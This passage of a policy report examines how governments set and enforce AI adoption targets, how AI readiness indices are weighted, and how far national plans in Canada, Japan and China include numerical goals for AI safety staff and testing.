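The State Council's policy doesn't mention the performance evaluation of officials. AI goals may still affect their careers, because the Communist Party and higher levels of government set the evaluation criteria separately. Edin (2003), in *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China*, described how township leaders signed performance contracts with their superiors. These contracts contained soft targets, hard targets and a few priority targets that outranked the rest. A leader who missed a priority target, such as the one for social order, lost credit for all other achievements.

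Research on economic growth suggests what might happen if AI goals entered such contracts. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that, from 1979 to 1995, leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to win promotion and less likely to lose their posts. But *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) found no evidence that growth helped officials rise within the party's Central Committee, whereas ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue did help. *Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) may partly explain the disagreement, because it found that growth counts for more in promotions at lower levels of government than at higher ones.

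Targets also tend to rise as they pass to lower levels of government. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Target Setting in Tournaments* that provinces usually set higher growth targets than the central government, and cities higher ones than their provinces. They attribute this to competition for promotion. The 75% promises in the UAE follow the same pattern, although two organisations are too few to show that competition caused it.

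These findings apply to AI only if superiors can compare one place with another. China publishes growth figures for every province, but nobody has defined the penetration rate, so superiors can't use it to rank provinces. They could easily rank provinces by the number of agents or benchmark enterprises. If AI goals affect promotions, they therefore probably do so through these counts, and mayors and county leaders will probably respond more strongly than provincial governors.

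### Two readings of "fault tolerance"

The State Council also wants to "refine application trial-and-error and fault tolerance management systems". The phrase is in a passage on helping companies and public bodies develop AI applications, alongside plans for pilot bases and incentives.

A critic could read it as permission to roll out systems carelessly. Officials have until 2027 to meet a high target, and if they expect to be forgiven for failures, they have less reason to test a system before launching it. The official benefits from a quick launch, while most of the harm falls on the people the system treats wrongly.

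It can also be read as protecting honest experiments. Officials who fear punishment for any mistake may avoid AI or, worse, launch a system and hide its errors. If they can safely report a failed pilot, others can learn from it. In 2016, Xi Jinping similarly told senior officials to treat mistakes from inexperience in new work differently from deliberate violations.

Suppose one city official buys a system to sort benefit claims and uses it across the whole city without testing it. Another tries the same system on past claims, introduces it in one district, finds that it often fails older applicants, and withdraws it. A rule that protects both officials supports the critic's reading, but one that protects only the second would encourage testing, because a documented test would become an official's best defence.

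The wording fits the more generous reading somewhat better. "Management systems" suggests rules with conditions, and the State Council also wants AI in government to advance in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". But the State Council doesn't state the conditions for forgiveness, so the ministries and local governments that write the detailed rules will determine which reading is right. Those rules should also keep forgiveness for the official separate from compensation for the victims, who lost the same amount of money whether or not the official was careful.

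The UAE could use the stricter kind of rule. A director there who withdraws a faulty agent lowers the share of converted services and looks slow in an assessment that includes speed. If a well-documented withdrawal counted in the director's favour, the assessment would discourage honesty less.

### Weak follow-up in the EU

Nearly all EU member states have an AI strategy, and some have detailed performance indicators. But the OECD surveyed and interviewed their officials in 2024 and found that few states had commissioned external evaluations or reported regularly to the public. A government may therefore miss a goal in its strategy without ever having to admit it.

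Budgets provide little additional control. Fewer than half of the member states have a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. Most fund AI through broader digital programmes and don't separate it in their accounts, so a finance ministry can't easily withhold money when an AI programme falls short. Without separate figures, nobody can reliably add up what each government contributes to the EU's target of €20 billion of investment a year, so progress towards it is hard to judge. The OECD recommends common EU-wide indicators, which would at least let governments compare their progress.

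Weak follow-up also has advantages. Officials have little reason to split services or shorten tests to meet a target that nobody will check, and they can drop a goal that turns out to be a bad idea. But, as Scotland's hospital waits showed, the public may get less of what the target was for. Governments that do without external evaluation also lose the information it could provide about slow adoption and failures in AI systems.

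### What makes a target bind

National targets have the most force in ministries and local governments when named individuals face consequences for the results. The UAE applies such consequences at every level, from ministers' assessments to junior employees' promotions, and two organisations have already promised more than the cabinet demanded. Most EU strategies lack them, which leaves even good indicators with little force. In China, personal consequences are the least certain part of the process, because they depend on what superiors write into local officials' evaluations.

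Attaching consequences to a target only makes officials produce the required number. Who defines the indicator and who checks the result determine whether officials must also achieve what the number is meant to measure. England's health department defined the waiting-time targets, and auditors and inspectors still found false records. Ministries in the UAE choose their own indicators, and the government hasn't announced an independent check of the results. The UAE's target therefore puts strong pressure on officials to report that they have converted half of their services to AI agents, but much weaker pressure to ensure that the agents work.

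Governments could use the same chain to demand safety. A minister who can lose standing for being slow could also lose it for launching an untested system. China's priority targets show how severe the penalty can be, since missing a single one cancelled the credit for everything else. The UAE's four published criteria for assessing ministers include no comparable penalty for cases where an AI agent wrongly refuses people a service.

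## What AI readiness indices measure and how governments use them

Many governments also compare themselves with one another using a readiness index, a published ranking that combines many indicators into one score for how prepared a country is to use or govern AI. A government can publicize a high rank and be embarrassed by a low one. If ministers want a higher rank, their incentive to build safety capacity depends partly on how many points it earns and how easily they can gain points in other ways.

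### How researchers build an index

A research group that wants to rank the imaginary country against others starts by choosing indicators, such as private investment in AI and whether the country has an AI safety institute. For the Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration*, which isn't about AI, researchers looked for recent, open data that officials could act on. Such data makes an index more useful, but officials can often change a document more easily than anything else an index measures.

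The indicators come in different units, so the group converts each to a scale from 0 to 100. A common formula is

score = 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where x is the country's own value. Say that investment is 0.1 billion crowns in the lowest country, 100 billion in the leading one and 5 billion in the imaginary country, which then scores 5. If the group applies the same formula to the logarithms of these sums, the imaginary country scores 57. The first version shows how close the country is to the leader, and the second treats every doubling of investment as equal progress. Either choice is defensible, but they give very different impressions of the same country.

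Next, the group has to deal with missing data. Suppose it has a country's figures for only six of the eight indicators in one pillar (a group of related indicators), and the country averages 60 on those six. The pillar score is 60 if the group ignores the gaps, 45 if it counts them as zeros, and 55 if it fills them with a regional average of 40. A group can also leave out countries with too many gaps. The Blavatnik index covers only countries with data for at least two thirds of its metrics, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Country selection*.

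Finally, the group chooses weights and combines the scores, usually by taking a weighted average. An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. If five pillars have equal weight, a country that scores 90 on four of them and 10 on the fifth, safety, gets 74 overall. If the group instead multiplied the five scores and took the fifth root, the country would get 58. That method suits a group that thinks fast computers can't make up for a lack of safety.

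### What a safety institute is worth

Suppose the group settles on five equal pillars, each with eight equal indicators, and uses the ordinary average. Each indicator is then worth

100 × 1/5 × 1/8 = 2.5 points

One indicator records whether the country has a safety institute, and another whether it has published ethical guidelines for AI. Each is worth 2.5 points. The guidelines cost the imaginary country 1 million crowns, while an institute with 200 staff and a testing laboratory costs 200 million a year. An institute with three staff and no laboratory would also earn 2.5 points, because the indicator records only whether an institute exists. If the group instead scored institutes by staff, with full marks for 200, the three-person institute would earn about 0.04 points.

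Real indices can be more lopsided than this, even when their makers describe the weights as equal. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, describes how the consultancy Oxford Insights calculated its Government AI Readiness Index for 2024. It averaged indicators into dimensions, dimensions into three pillars, and pillars into a final score, with equal weights at every step. One of the four dimensions in the government pillar, called "vision", contained a single indicator: whether the country had a national AI strategy. The dimension for governance and ethics contained five. The weights were therefore

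national AI strategy: 100 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 8.3 points

each governance indicator: 100 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1.7 points

Having a national strategy counted as much toward the score as data protection law, cybersecurity, regulatory quality, ethical principles and accountability combined. None of those five indicators measured whether anyone tested or audited AI systems.

### How much of each index concerns assurance

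Puerta Pereira compares nine indices. Some mainly cover AI development and adoption, some cover governance, and a few cover both. For six of the nine, the table shows the indicators that come closest to measuring assurance.

| Index | Indicators | Closest to assurance | Share of score | What these indicators record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2024 | About 40 | 5 on governance and ethics | 8.3% | Laws, principles and general quality of government |
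| AI Preparedness Index (International Monetary Fund) | 28 | 2 on regulation, neither specific to AI | 25% | General quality of law and government |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (Stanford University) | 42 | 6 on responsible AI | Adjustable | Papers submitted to conferences |
| Global AI Index (Tortoise Media) | 122 | None among the main measures | None | – |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 19 | 3 on impact assessment, human oversight and safety | 16%, before an adjustment | Policies and actions |
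| AI and Democratic Values Index | 12 | 1 on independent oversight | 8.3% | That an oversight body or mechanism exists |

The share of an index's score given to a category can be misleading. A quarter of the International Monetary Fund's index is for "regulation and ethics", but the two indicators in that category are how well the law adapts to digital business and how effective and accountable the government is. The other three quarters include fixed telephone lines, tariffs and the reliability of the post. These may well affect how much a country gains from AI, but a government could open or close a safety institute without directly changing any of the index's indicators.

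The responsible AI pillar of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool counts submissions to six academic conferences. Submissions are a reasonable sign of expertise, but a country could score highly for its universities' research on bias even if its ministries test no AI systems. According to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a panel of experts helped set the default weights. Users can give responsible AI more weight, but the pillar would still measure only conference submissions. The United States has ranked first every year since 2018, but smaller countries such as Singapore lead when the indicators are adjusted for population.

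The Global AI Index combines the absolute size of a country's AI sector with its size relative to the population or economy. Its measures of the "operating environment" are AI in legislation, public trust and the mobility of AI workers. (An industry association, WITSA (2026), has launched a different Global AI Index covering 128 economies.)

Indices built around governance come closer to measuring assurance. For the Global Index on Responsible AI, researchers assess 138 countries on 19 themes, including impact assessments, public procurement, access to redress, and "safety, accuracy and reliability". They score each theme separately for government policies, government actions and the work of universities, companies and civil society. They then adjust the scores with a coefficient for each country, meant to reflect how effective its policies and actions are. But a coefficient for a whole country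 can't show whether its benefits agency tests AI more carefully than its tax office. Puerta Pereira also notes that the index measures stated commitments and policies rather than how countries deploy AI.

The AI and Democratic Values Index uses a simpler method, in which experts answer 12 questions about each country, with one point for yes and half a point for partly. Four questions cover whether the country has endorsed particular principles, declarations, treaties or resolutions, and three cover whether it has implemented them. A country therefore gets as much credit for endorsing the OECD's AI principles as for carrying them out.

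The AGILE Index, which evaluates AI governance in 40 countries, has 43 indicators in four pillars. The readiness assessment from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, is instead a long questionnaire that leads to a report on each country with recommendations. It doesn't rank countries, so governments have less to boast about but also less reason to hide weaknesses from the assessors.

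### Inside the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index

Earlier editions of the Government AI Readiness Index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The redesigned index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". It scores 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars. The governance pillar covers principles, rights and compliance with rules. The resilience pillar covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of AI, including new risks to safety and security.

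Anyone can estimate the pillars' weights from the published scores and ranks. If all six pillars counted equally, Denmark would come fifth, but it came 11th. The following weights reproduce the order of the top 50 countries exactly:

| Pillar | Weight |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 25% |
| Development and diffusion | 25% |
| Governance | 15% |
| Public sector adoption | 15% |
| Policy capacity | 10% |
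| Resilience | 10% |

Governance and resilience together make up a quarter of the score, and assurance is only part of each. This is an improvement on 2024, when governance and ethics made up a twelfth. But a government gains 2.5 points overall by raising its infrastructure score by 10 points, and only 1 by raising its resilience score by the same amount. These differences matter because countries' scores are close together. An extra 2.5 points would have moved Denmark from 11th to fourth.

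The UAE ranks 19th overall. It scores 97 for public sector adoption, second only to Estonia, but 43 for resilience, behind 81 other countries. That pattern fits a government that has pushed adoption hard and given less attention to the consequences. But Libya scores higher for resilience, at 48, so the resilience score may not be a reliable guide to how well a country would cope with a failing AI system.

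Researchers appear to score policy capacity by awarding fixed numbers of points for particular documents and commitments. Eleven countries, including Barbados and Tanzania, score exactly 15.5. Egypt and Serbia score 100, ahead of the United States with 92.5 and Germany with 84.5. Nigeria ranked 35th on policy capacity and 70th overall after it published detailed policy documents and increased its investment in AI.

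Iida and colleagues do look at what the strategies contain. In sub-Saharan Africa, they found that 13 countries had committed in their strategies to monitoring AI risks, but only four had included a detailed method for assessing them. Fourteen were developing ethical principles, but only Namibia had published any. These distinctions are useful, although including a detailed method in a strategy does not prove that officials use it.

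The researchers also think that China's rank understates its capabilities, because outsiders have limited information about what its government does and little access to deployment data. China scores only 49 for public sector adoption, compared with 75 to 93 on the other five pillars. With the weights above, a score of 80 on that pillar would have moved China from eighth place to second. The index therefore partly measures how much evidence a government publishes. This can also distort safety comparisons, because a country that tests AI systems in secret may get less credit than one that publishes guidelines and tests nothing.

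### How governments use their ranks

Governments cite good ranks as achievements. Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised the country's rise from 76th to 60th, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*. Saudi Arabia's state news agency reported that the kingdom had ranked first in the Middle East and North Africa. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) presented this rank as evidence of rapid progress in using AI across public services, although public sector adoption appears to make up only 15% of the score.

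These reports came out in December 2025, and the ranks were wrong. The following month, Iida and colleagues replaced the scores with corrected ones. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, gives several of the original ranks:

| Country | First published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8 | 5 |
| China | 6 | 8 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 |
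| Indonesia | 42 | 46 |
| Kazakhstan | 60 | 58 |

Indonesia fell four places and the Philippines rose six without either government doing anything. The 2023 edition also needed minor corrections two weeks after it came out (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023, *Government AI Readiness Index 2023*). Changes from one year to the next are even harder to interpret. Between 2024 and 2025 the index went from about 40 indicators to 69 and from three pillars to six, so Kazakhstan's rise could reflect better policy, a different method, or both.

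Governments cite poor ranks to justify new policies. In its strategy, the Government of Canada cites the country's ranks in the KPMG and University of Melbourne survey, which were 44th of 47 on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI. It also reports that Canada is 15th in the world for individual use of AI, at 37% of people. In the Government AI Readiness Index, Canada came 12th of 195. These ranks could all be accurate because they measure different things, so a minister can cite the 44th place to seek money for training or the 12th to attract investors.

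Canada's low ranks seem to have influenced its policy. The strategy calls low literacy and low trust the "binding constraints" on adoption and promises free training. A rank based on a public survey is harder to improve than one based on documents, because the government has to reach enough people to change the average answer. But Canada could train millions of people and still rank 44th if other countries trained just as many.

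Some governments have made their rank in an index a goal in itself. Türkiye's national AI strategy, published in 2021, aimed for a place among the top 20 countries in international AI indices by 2025. Iida and colleagues ranked it 53rd that year. The goal has a level and a date, but other organisations produce the indices and can change them at any time. Officials could make real progress and still miss the goal because a foreign consultancy added a pillar to its index.

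### The precedent of Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking, launched in 2003, shows how much effort governments will put into improving their rank. The Bank's researchers recorded how each country's rules would affect a standard imaginary company, such as how many steps and days it would need to register. Governments could see exactly which changes would earn them points. India's government aimed for the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

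Many of these reforms were worthwhile, because registering a company in fewer steps saves entrepreneurs time whatever the minister's motive. But in most countries the Bank collected data only in the largest city, and in India only in Delhi and Mumbai. An Indian minister who cared about the rank had more reason to speed up building permits in those two cities than elsewhere in the country.

The staff who compiled the data also came under pressure. The Bank suspended the ranking in August 2020 and found irregularities in the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. China had ranked 78th but should have been 85th. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank's board had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior management while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries.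 Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when the data were changed, denied wrongdoing and kept her later post as head of the International Monetary Fund. The Bank abolished the ranking in September 2021.

Its replacement, Business Ready, gives separate scores for regulations, public services, and how easily firms can comply in practice. It draws some of its evidence from surveys of firms. A government can therefore no longer get full marks by changing the law alone.

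AI indices have some of the same weaknesses. Oxford Insights sells advice to governments that it also ranks, as the World Bank did. Its clients include Bulgaria's e-government ministry, and it has worked with the government of Kenya and the UN on building AI capacity in the public sector. Nothing suggests that clients get better scores, and anyone can download the full dataset to look for oddities.

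The evidence that governments change policy to improve their ranks is much weaker for AI indices than it was for Doing Business. Press releases show that governments care about their AI ranks, but a government that publishes a strategy may have wanted one regardless of its rank. ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, reported a discussion of indices in which participants worried that governments would choose "shortcut" changes that raise a score without improving people's lives. Governments can take such shortcuts in AI indices without falsifying data, especially where a document earns as many points as a laboratory.

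### Why index makers keep ranking countries

Makers of indices reply that without them, governments would judge their progress by anecdote. Puerta Pereira traces this argument to the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, whose 2017 proposal led to Stanford's AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) adds that a simplified index can show where a country needs policy support. An official who wants a safety institute may find it easier to persuade the finance ministry if a neighbouring country gains points for having one. Indices can also expose empty promises. Iida and colleagues point out that many countries with AI strategies still lack dedicated funding.

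They also deny that there is one correct way to prepare for AI. They give credit for both binding law and voluntary rules, and say they have kept a strong focus on outcomes while also checking whether governments protect rights and national security. To fill gaps in their evidence, they invite governments to submit material for the 2026 edition. This should help countries whose good work is hard to find online. But officials will presumably send their best examples, and a government with a large communications team can send more of them.

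The OECD has built an alternative tied more closely to agreed standards. Its index uses 28 AI-specific indicators to track how well member countries carry out its recommendation on trustworthy AI (OECD, 2026). According to the OECD's *AI Index*, one aim is to assess whether policies are trustworthy as well as innovative. The technical paper explains how the OECD fills gaps, scales the data and chooses weights, so critics can test whether different choices would change a country's result.

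The OECD also scores governments' use of AI in its Digital Government Index. Officials answer questions about strategies, oversight and advisory bodies, transparency in the use of algorithms, and where they use AI. They have a reason to describe their own government favourably, but the OECD still found that governments do better at strategies and policy frameworks than at implementation and monitoring, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*. That finding covers digital government as a whole, not just AI, and the OECD could make it because it scored implementation separately from planning.

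## Whether safety capacity appears in national targets

An index can give a country points for having an AI safety institute without recording how many people work there. Governments could include that number in their national strategies, next to the share of firms they want to use AI. Readers can check whether they do by listing every numerical commitment in a strategy and sorting the list by what each number measures. A promise to hire 100 evaluators would count as safety staff, a promise to audit 50 government systems a year as safety work, and a promise to halve the share of benefit claims that AI systems wrongly refuse as a safety outcome. The other numbers concern adoption and its expected effects, infrastructure or skills.

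Budget lines need separate rows, because a ministry can spend its whole budget without testing any systems. Forecasts that a government only cites don't count as commitments, nor do promises to reach "all" of a group without a figure.

### Four plans compared

The table sorts the numbers in four plans: Canada's strategy; Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025); its successor, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026); and the Chinese State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which contains the 70% target.

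| | Canada, 2026 | Japan, December 2025 | Japan, July 2026 | China, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption and its effects | 60% of firms by 2034; up to 250,000 jobs by 2031; 3% more GDP | None | None | 70% penetration of smart devices and agents by 2027, 90% by 2030 |
| Infrastructure | A supercomputer by 2031; 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030 (proposed); a health-data platform in five more provinces; double the electricity grid | None | None | None |
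| Skills | 1 million students; 3,000 teachers; up to 90,000 jobs and placements; nearly 200 research chairs; workforce alliances in six sectors | None | None | None |
| Safety staff | None | About twice the safety institute's current staff, "immediately" | None | None |
| Safety work done | None | None | None | None |
| Safety outcomes | None | None | None | None |
| Budget for safety | C$50 million | None | None | None |
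| Budget for other goals | C$2.1–2.3 billion of new money | None | None | None |

Only one of the 12 cells for safety staff, work and outcomes contains a number. It is for Japan's first plan, which sets no other numerical goal. By contrast, Canada and China follow the expected pattern of setting numerical goals for adoption but not for safety.

Three governments are far too few to show what is typical. All three run large economies, and none is poor. The sample omits Britain, which has one of the largest safety institutes, and the EU, which has a binding AI law. Adding well-known targets, such as South Korea's adoption target of 40% of manufacturers, would not help, because confirming that a government's plan has no numerical safety target requires reading the whole plan.

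The four documents also serve different purposes. Canada's strategy announces spending. Japan's plans are required by law, and the government intends to revise them every year. China's policy sets a general direction for ministries and provinces to adapt to local conditions. An empty cell therefore means only that the number is absent from that document. It may exist in a budget or a law.

### Canada's ten safety actions

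The Canadian government lists 11 outcomes for its strategy. The first is to protect Canadians, particularly children, against AI risks and online harms, and it has neither a number nor a date. Six of the others include a number, but the list gives none for students' access to AI agents, small firms' access to public computing power or a planned alliance with other countries.

The chapter on protection contains ten actions. Four are about law and democracy: a new consumer privacy law, online safety laws, measures against AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference in elections, and a review of how the government uses personal information. The other six are about AI systems. The government will expand the safety institute, work on ways to label AI-generated content, cooperate with leading AI companies on cyber threats, certify trustworthy products, renew funding for AI standards, and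 speed up the use of Canadian technology against fraud and cyberattacks. The C$50 million for the institute is the only number in the ten actions, and none has a deadline.

The institute is to use the money to track emerging risks, do technical research and publish "transparent evaluations of AI models". The government doesn't say how many years the money must last. If an evaluator costs C$200,000 a year including equipment, C$50 million pays for 50 people over five years or 25 over ten. The government also doesn't say how many models the institute should evaluate, or whether it should finish before Canadians start using them, so the institute could spend all the money, publish one evaluation and still meet the strategy's requirements.

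The strategy's spending lines add up to between C$2.2 billion and C$2.4 billion, excluding money from earlier budgets and existing programmes. The range depends on whether two health-data projects are part of the C$200 million health programme. The safety institute gets just over 2% of the total. The true share for safety is somewhat higher, because that figure excludes standards and certification, for which the government gives no amounts.

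The certification programme is meant to help Canadians "identify trustworthy AI products in the marketplace". Its usefulness will depend on who tests the products, whether sellers have to apply, and what happens when a company updates a certified product, none of which the government has settled yet. A large number of certificates wouldn't prove much by itself, since a lenient certifier can issue them quickly.

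The government writes that monitoring and reporting AI incidents would help people make informed choices, but none of the ten actions creates a system for doing it.

The closest thing to a safety outcome is in the chapter on culture and inclusion, where the government promises that its own AI systems will "perform equally well in both official languages". Testers could check this by asking a system the same questions in English and French and comparing the error rates. A benefits assistant that got 4% of English questions and 7% of French ones wrong would fail. The promise has no date or margin of tolerance, but it applies to every system and concerns how well the systems work, which none of the strategy's numerical targets does.

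Canada may also be able to draw on other countries' safety capacity. It plans to develop shared evaluation standards with Germany and is working with Australia's safety institute on evaluation expertise. A small institute can cover more models if it divides the work with partners that publish their findings.

The missing numbers are a problem even for a minister who cares only about adoption, because the government expects protection to speed up adoption. If adoption stalls at 35% in 2030, weak protection could be the cause, but none of the strategy's targets would help officials find out whether it was.

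### Japan's promise to double its institute

Japan's cabinet approved the country's first AI plan on 23 December 2025. In it, the government promised to "immediately expand staffing" at Japan's AI Safety Institute to about twice the existing level. The government's benchmark was Britain's AI Security Institute, with about 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million.

The Japanese institute had roughly 30 staff at the time, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). Doubling that would give it about 60, less than a third of the British institute's staff. On 19 December a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed this increase as a first step, paid for from that year's supplementary budget. On the same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told two of her ministers to aim for 200 people, as in Britain.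 Both the proposal and the instruction appear in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a paper on strengthening the institute.

Three months later the institute had not visibly grown. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), dated 31 March, puts the institute's staff at about 30, including part-timers, compared with about 60 each at its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office. No later count for Japan appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the staff has doubled since. March was also early to judge, because recruiting specialists takes months and Japan's new financial year starts in April.

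The institute's own account suggests that staffing and coordination are obstacles as well as money. AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to attract them. The institute also describes itself as a "virtual organization" that works with a dozen ministries and agencies and five research and technology bodies, each with its own rules for handling information, which slows decisions. The party committee had anticipated some of these problems and wanted every ministry to lend staff to the institute, and the institute to be able to pay more than the civil service does.

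In the second plan, of July 2026, the government still wants to "expand staffing" by recruiting technical experts, but the plan omits both the doubling and the British benchmark. Officials may have dropped a figure they were struggling to reach, or they may have thought the prime minister's goal of 200 had replaced it. Whatever the reason, the promise became much easier to keep, because an institute that grew from 30 people to 31 would satisfy it.

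The rest of the safety chapter became more detailed. The government now plans to write rules for public bodies that introduce AI agents, use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in critical government systems, and expand advice services for people harmed by AI. It also wants a mechanism that feeds the institute's evaluation results into ministries' rules and operations. This mechanism may matter more than another 30 staff, because an evaluation protects nobody unless the ministry that runs the system acts on it. Japan has probably not lost interest in safety, although comparing only the numbers in the two plans would give that impression.

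A staff count also doesn't show what the staff do. The institute's 30 people work in six teams. In the year to March 2026, they released free software for testing AI systems, an approach to handling AI incidents, and guidance on data quality and on appointing a chief AI officer. They also worked on international standards and took part in a red-teaming exercise in Singapore, in which participants attack a system to find its weaknesses. But the institute lists in-house evaluation among its future tasks, and writes that it "will start building" an environment for independent testing. If the institute doubled its staff and assigned all the new people to guidance, Japan would meet its target without testing more models.

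### The 50% and 80% goals that Japan didn't adopt

Press reports from December 2025 disagree about whether Japan also had an adoption target. Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (2025) describes a draft of the first plan, obtained on 5 December, in which the government aimed to raise the share of the public using AI to 50% and eventually to 80%. The baseline was the 26.7% of people in Japan who had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. The draft also included a policy to attract about 1 trillion yen of private investment.

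A week later, Asia News Network reported that members of an expert panel had asked for numerical targets for the public's use of AI and for investment, and that the government had refused because it was too early. The final text contains neither percentage and no investment figure, so the two goals were in a draft but not in the adopted plan. Officials may have removed them before the panel discussed the draft, or more than one version may have circulated.

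The refusal made some sense, because when adoption rises quickly, a government can easily set a target that people will reach without its help. The share of individuals using generative AI in Japan tripled from 9% to 27% in one year, according to survey results in *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), a presentation by a Cabinet Office official. The presentation still used the comparison with China and the United States to argue that Japan was far behind, so a government can use an adoption rate to put pressure on itself without making it a target.

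In its second plan, Japan's government wants "almost all citizens" to use AI routinely, but it sets no percentage or date. A footnote cites projections that faster adoption will raise the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by 0.2 percentage points, and that combined public and private investment in three areas of AI and semiconductors will reach 101.6 trillion yen by the 2040 financial year. These are forecasts, like Canada's GDP figure, but Japan does not include them in its list of goals as Canada does.

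Japan set one adoption target outside its plan. In her instructions of 19 December, Prime Minister Takaichi called for thorough use of Gennai, the government's own AI platform, by more than 100,000 government staff from May 2026, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan. By July the government put the number at 180,000. She also set a target of 200 safety staff on the same day, and the last known count was 30.

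A ministry can give thousands of employees access to software in an afternoon, but it has to recruit evaluators one at a time and persuade each to accept a civil servant's salary. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from this comparison that officials cared only about adoption. The comparison does show that setting numerical targets for both adoption and safety doesn't produce equal progress. A government that does so can expect adoption to advance faster unless it also removes the obstacles to hiring.

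### China's safety clauses

The State Council deals with safety mainly in the last two of the 14 numbered items in its policy. In one, it tells departments to refine AI laws and ethics codes and to "optimize" the systems by which developers submit AI for security assessment and file it with the authorities. In the other, it names specific risks, including models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, false output and biased algorithms. It asks for advance assessment, continued monitoring, risk warnings and an emergency response system, with rules that vary by category and level of risk.

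These clauses cover most of what assurance involves, but unlike the adoption goals, they have no numbers or deadlines. The ministries that turned the policy into a plan for manufacturing also set a goal of 1,000 industrial agents but no figure for safety.

China's policy is hard to compare with others because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). One section on *anquan* is largely about using AI for policing, disaster prevention and national security. A researcher who counted uses of the word would overestimate how much attention the State Council pays to whether AI systems themselves are safe.

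### What larger studies have counted

Researchers have compared many more strategies than these, but mostly recorded topics rather than numerical targets. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories for AI strategies and found that 95 had one. They analysed 74 national strategies publicly available in English, including updated versions, and recorded whether each contained particular goals, methods and principles.

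| Element | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI as a principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity as a goal | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI as a goal | 59 |
| Laws and regulation as a method | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Almost every government endorses ethical AI, but fewer than half of the strategies treat law and regulation as a way to achieve it. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments use ethical language without acting on it. Their data fit that description but don't prove it, because a strategy gets the same mark for one sentence about ethics as for a chapter, and researchers who read only strategies can't see what a government does elsewhere. However, mentions of explainability and reliability, which are closer to something an engineer can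 test, became more common after 2020.

Azin and Zandhessami found a similar mismatch in a smaller sample of 15 to 20 strategies. Governments with coherent strategies tended to fund innovation to support their economic goals. A common weakness was ethical goals without matching regulation.

The most detailed evidence from poorer countries comes from Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. They read the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union, and rated how prominent economic development and safety were in each. Development came out as "high" in all of them. The ratings for safety varied widely:

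| Prominence of safety | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing and categorizing risks. Kenya's strategy addresses job losses, the power of large platforms and foreign companies' exploitation of local data. Where governments discussed safety, they focused on existing harms such as disinformation, bias and breaches of privacy. They gave little attention to the concentration of power in a few companies or to the risks of much more capable AI.

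Iluobe and Selvan also rated 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African governments and the African Union. Nine countries appear in both sets of ratings. Safety was less prominent in the public statements than in the strategy for four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), equally prominent for another four, and more prominent only for South Africa. The gap was widest in Ethiopia, where safety was rated "medium to high" in the strategy and "low" in public statements. Ministers may prefer to announce good news, but officials may still learn more about the government's priorities from ministers' speeches than from the text of a strategy.

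These ratings are judgements about emphasis, and 35 statements are a small sample. A high rating doesn't mean that a country employs anyone to test AI systems. Iluobe and Selvan caution that strategies often contain ambitions a government can't carry out in the near term. The studies support the finding that governments promote economic benefits more consistently than safety, but they can't show how many governments have set numerical targets for safety staff or tests.

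### Is safety a low priority?

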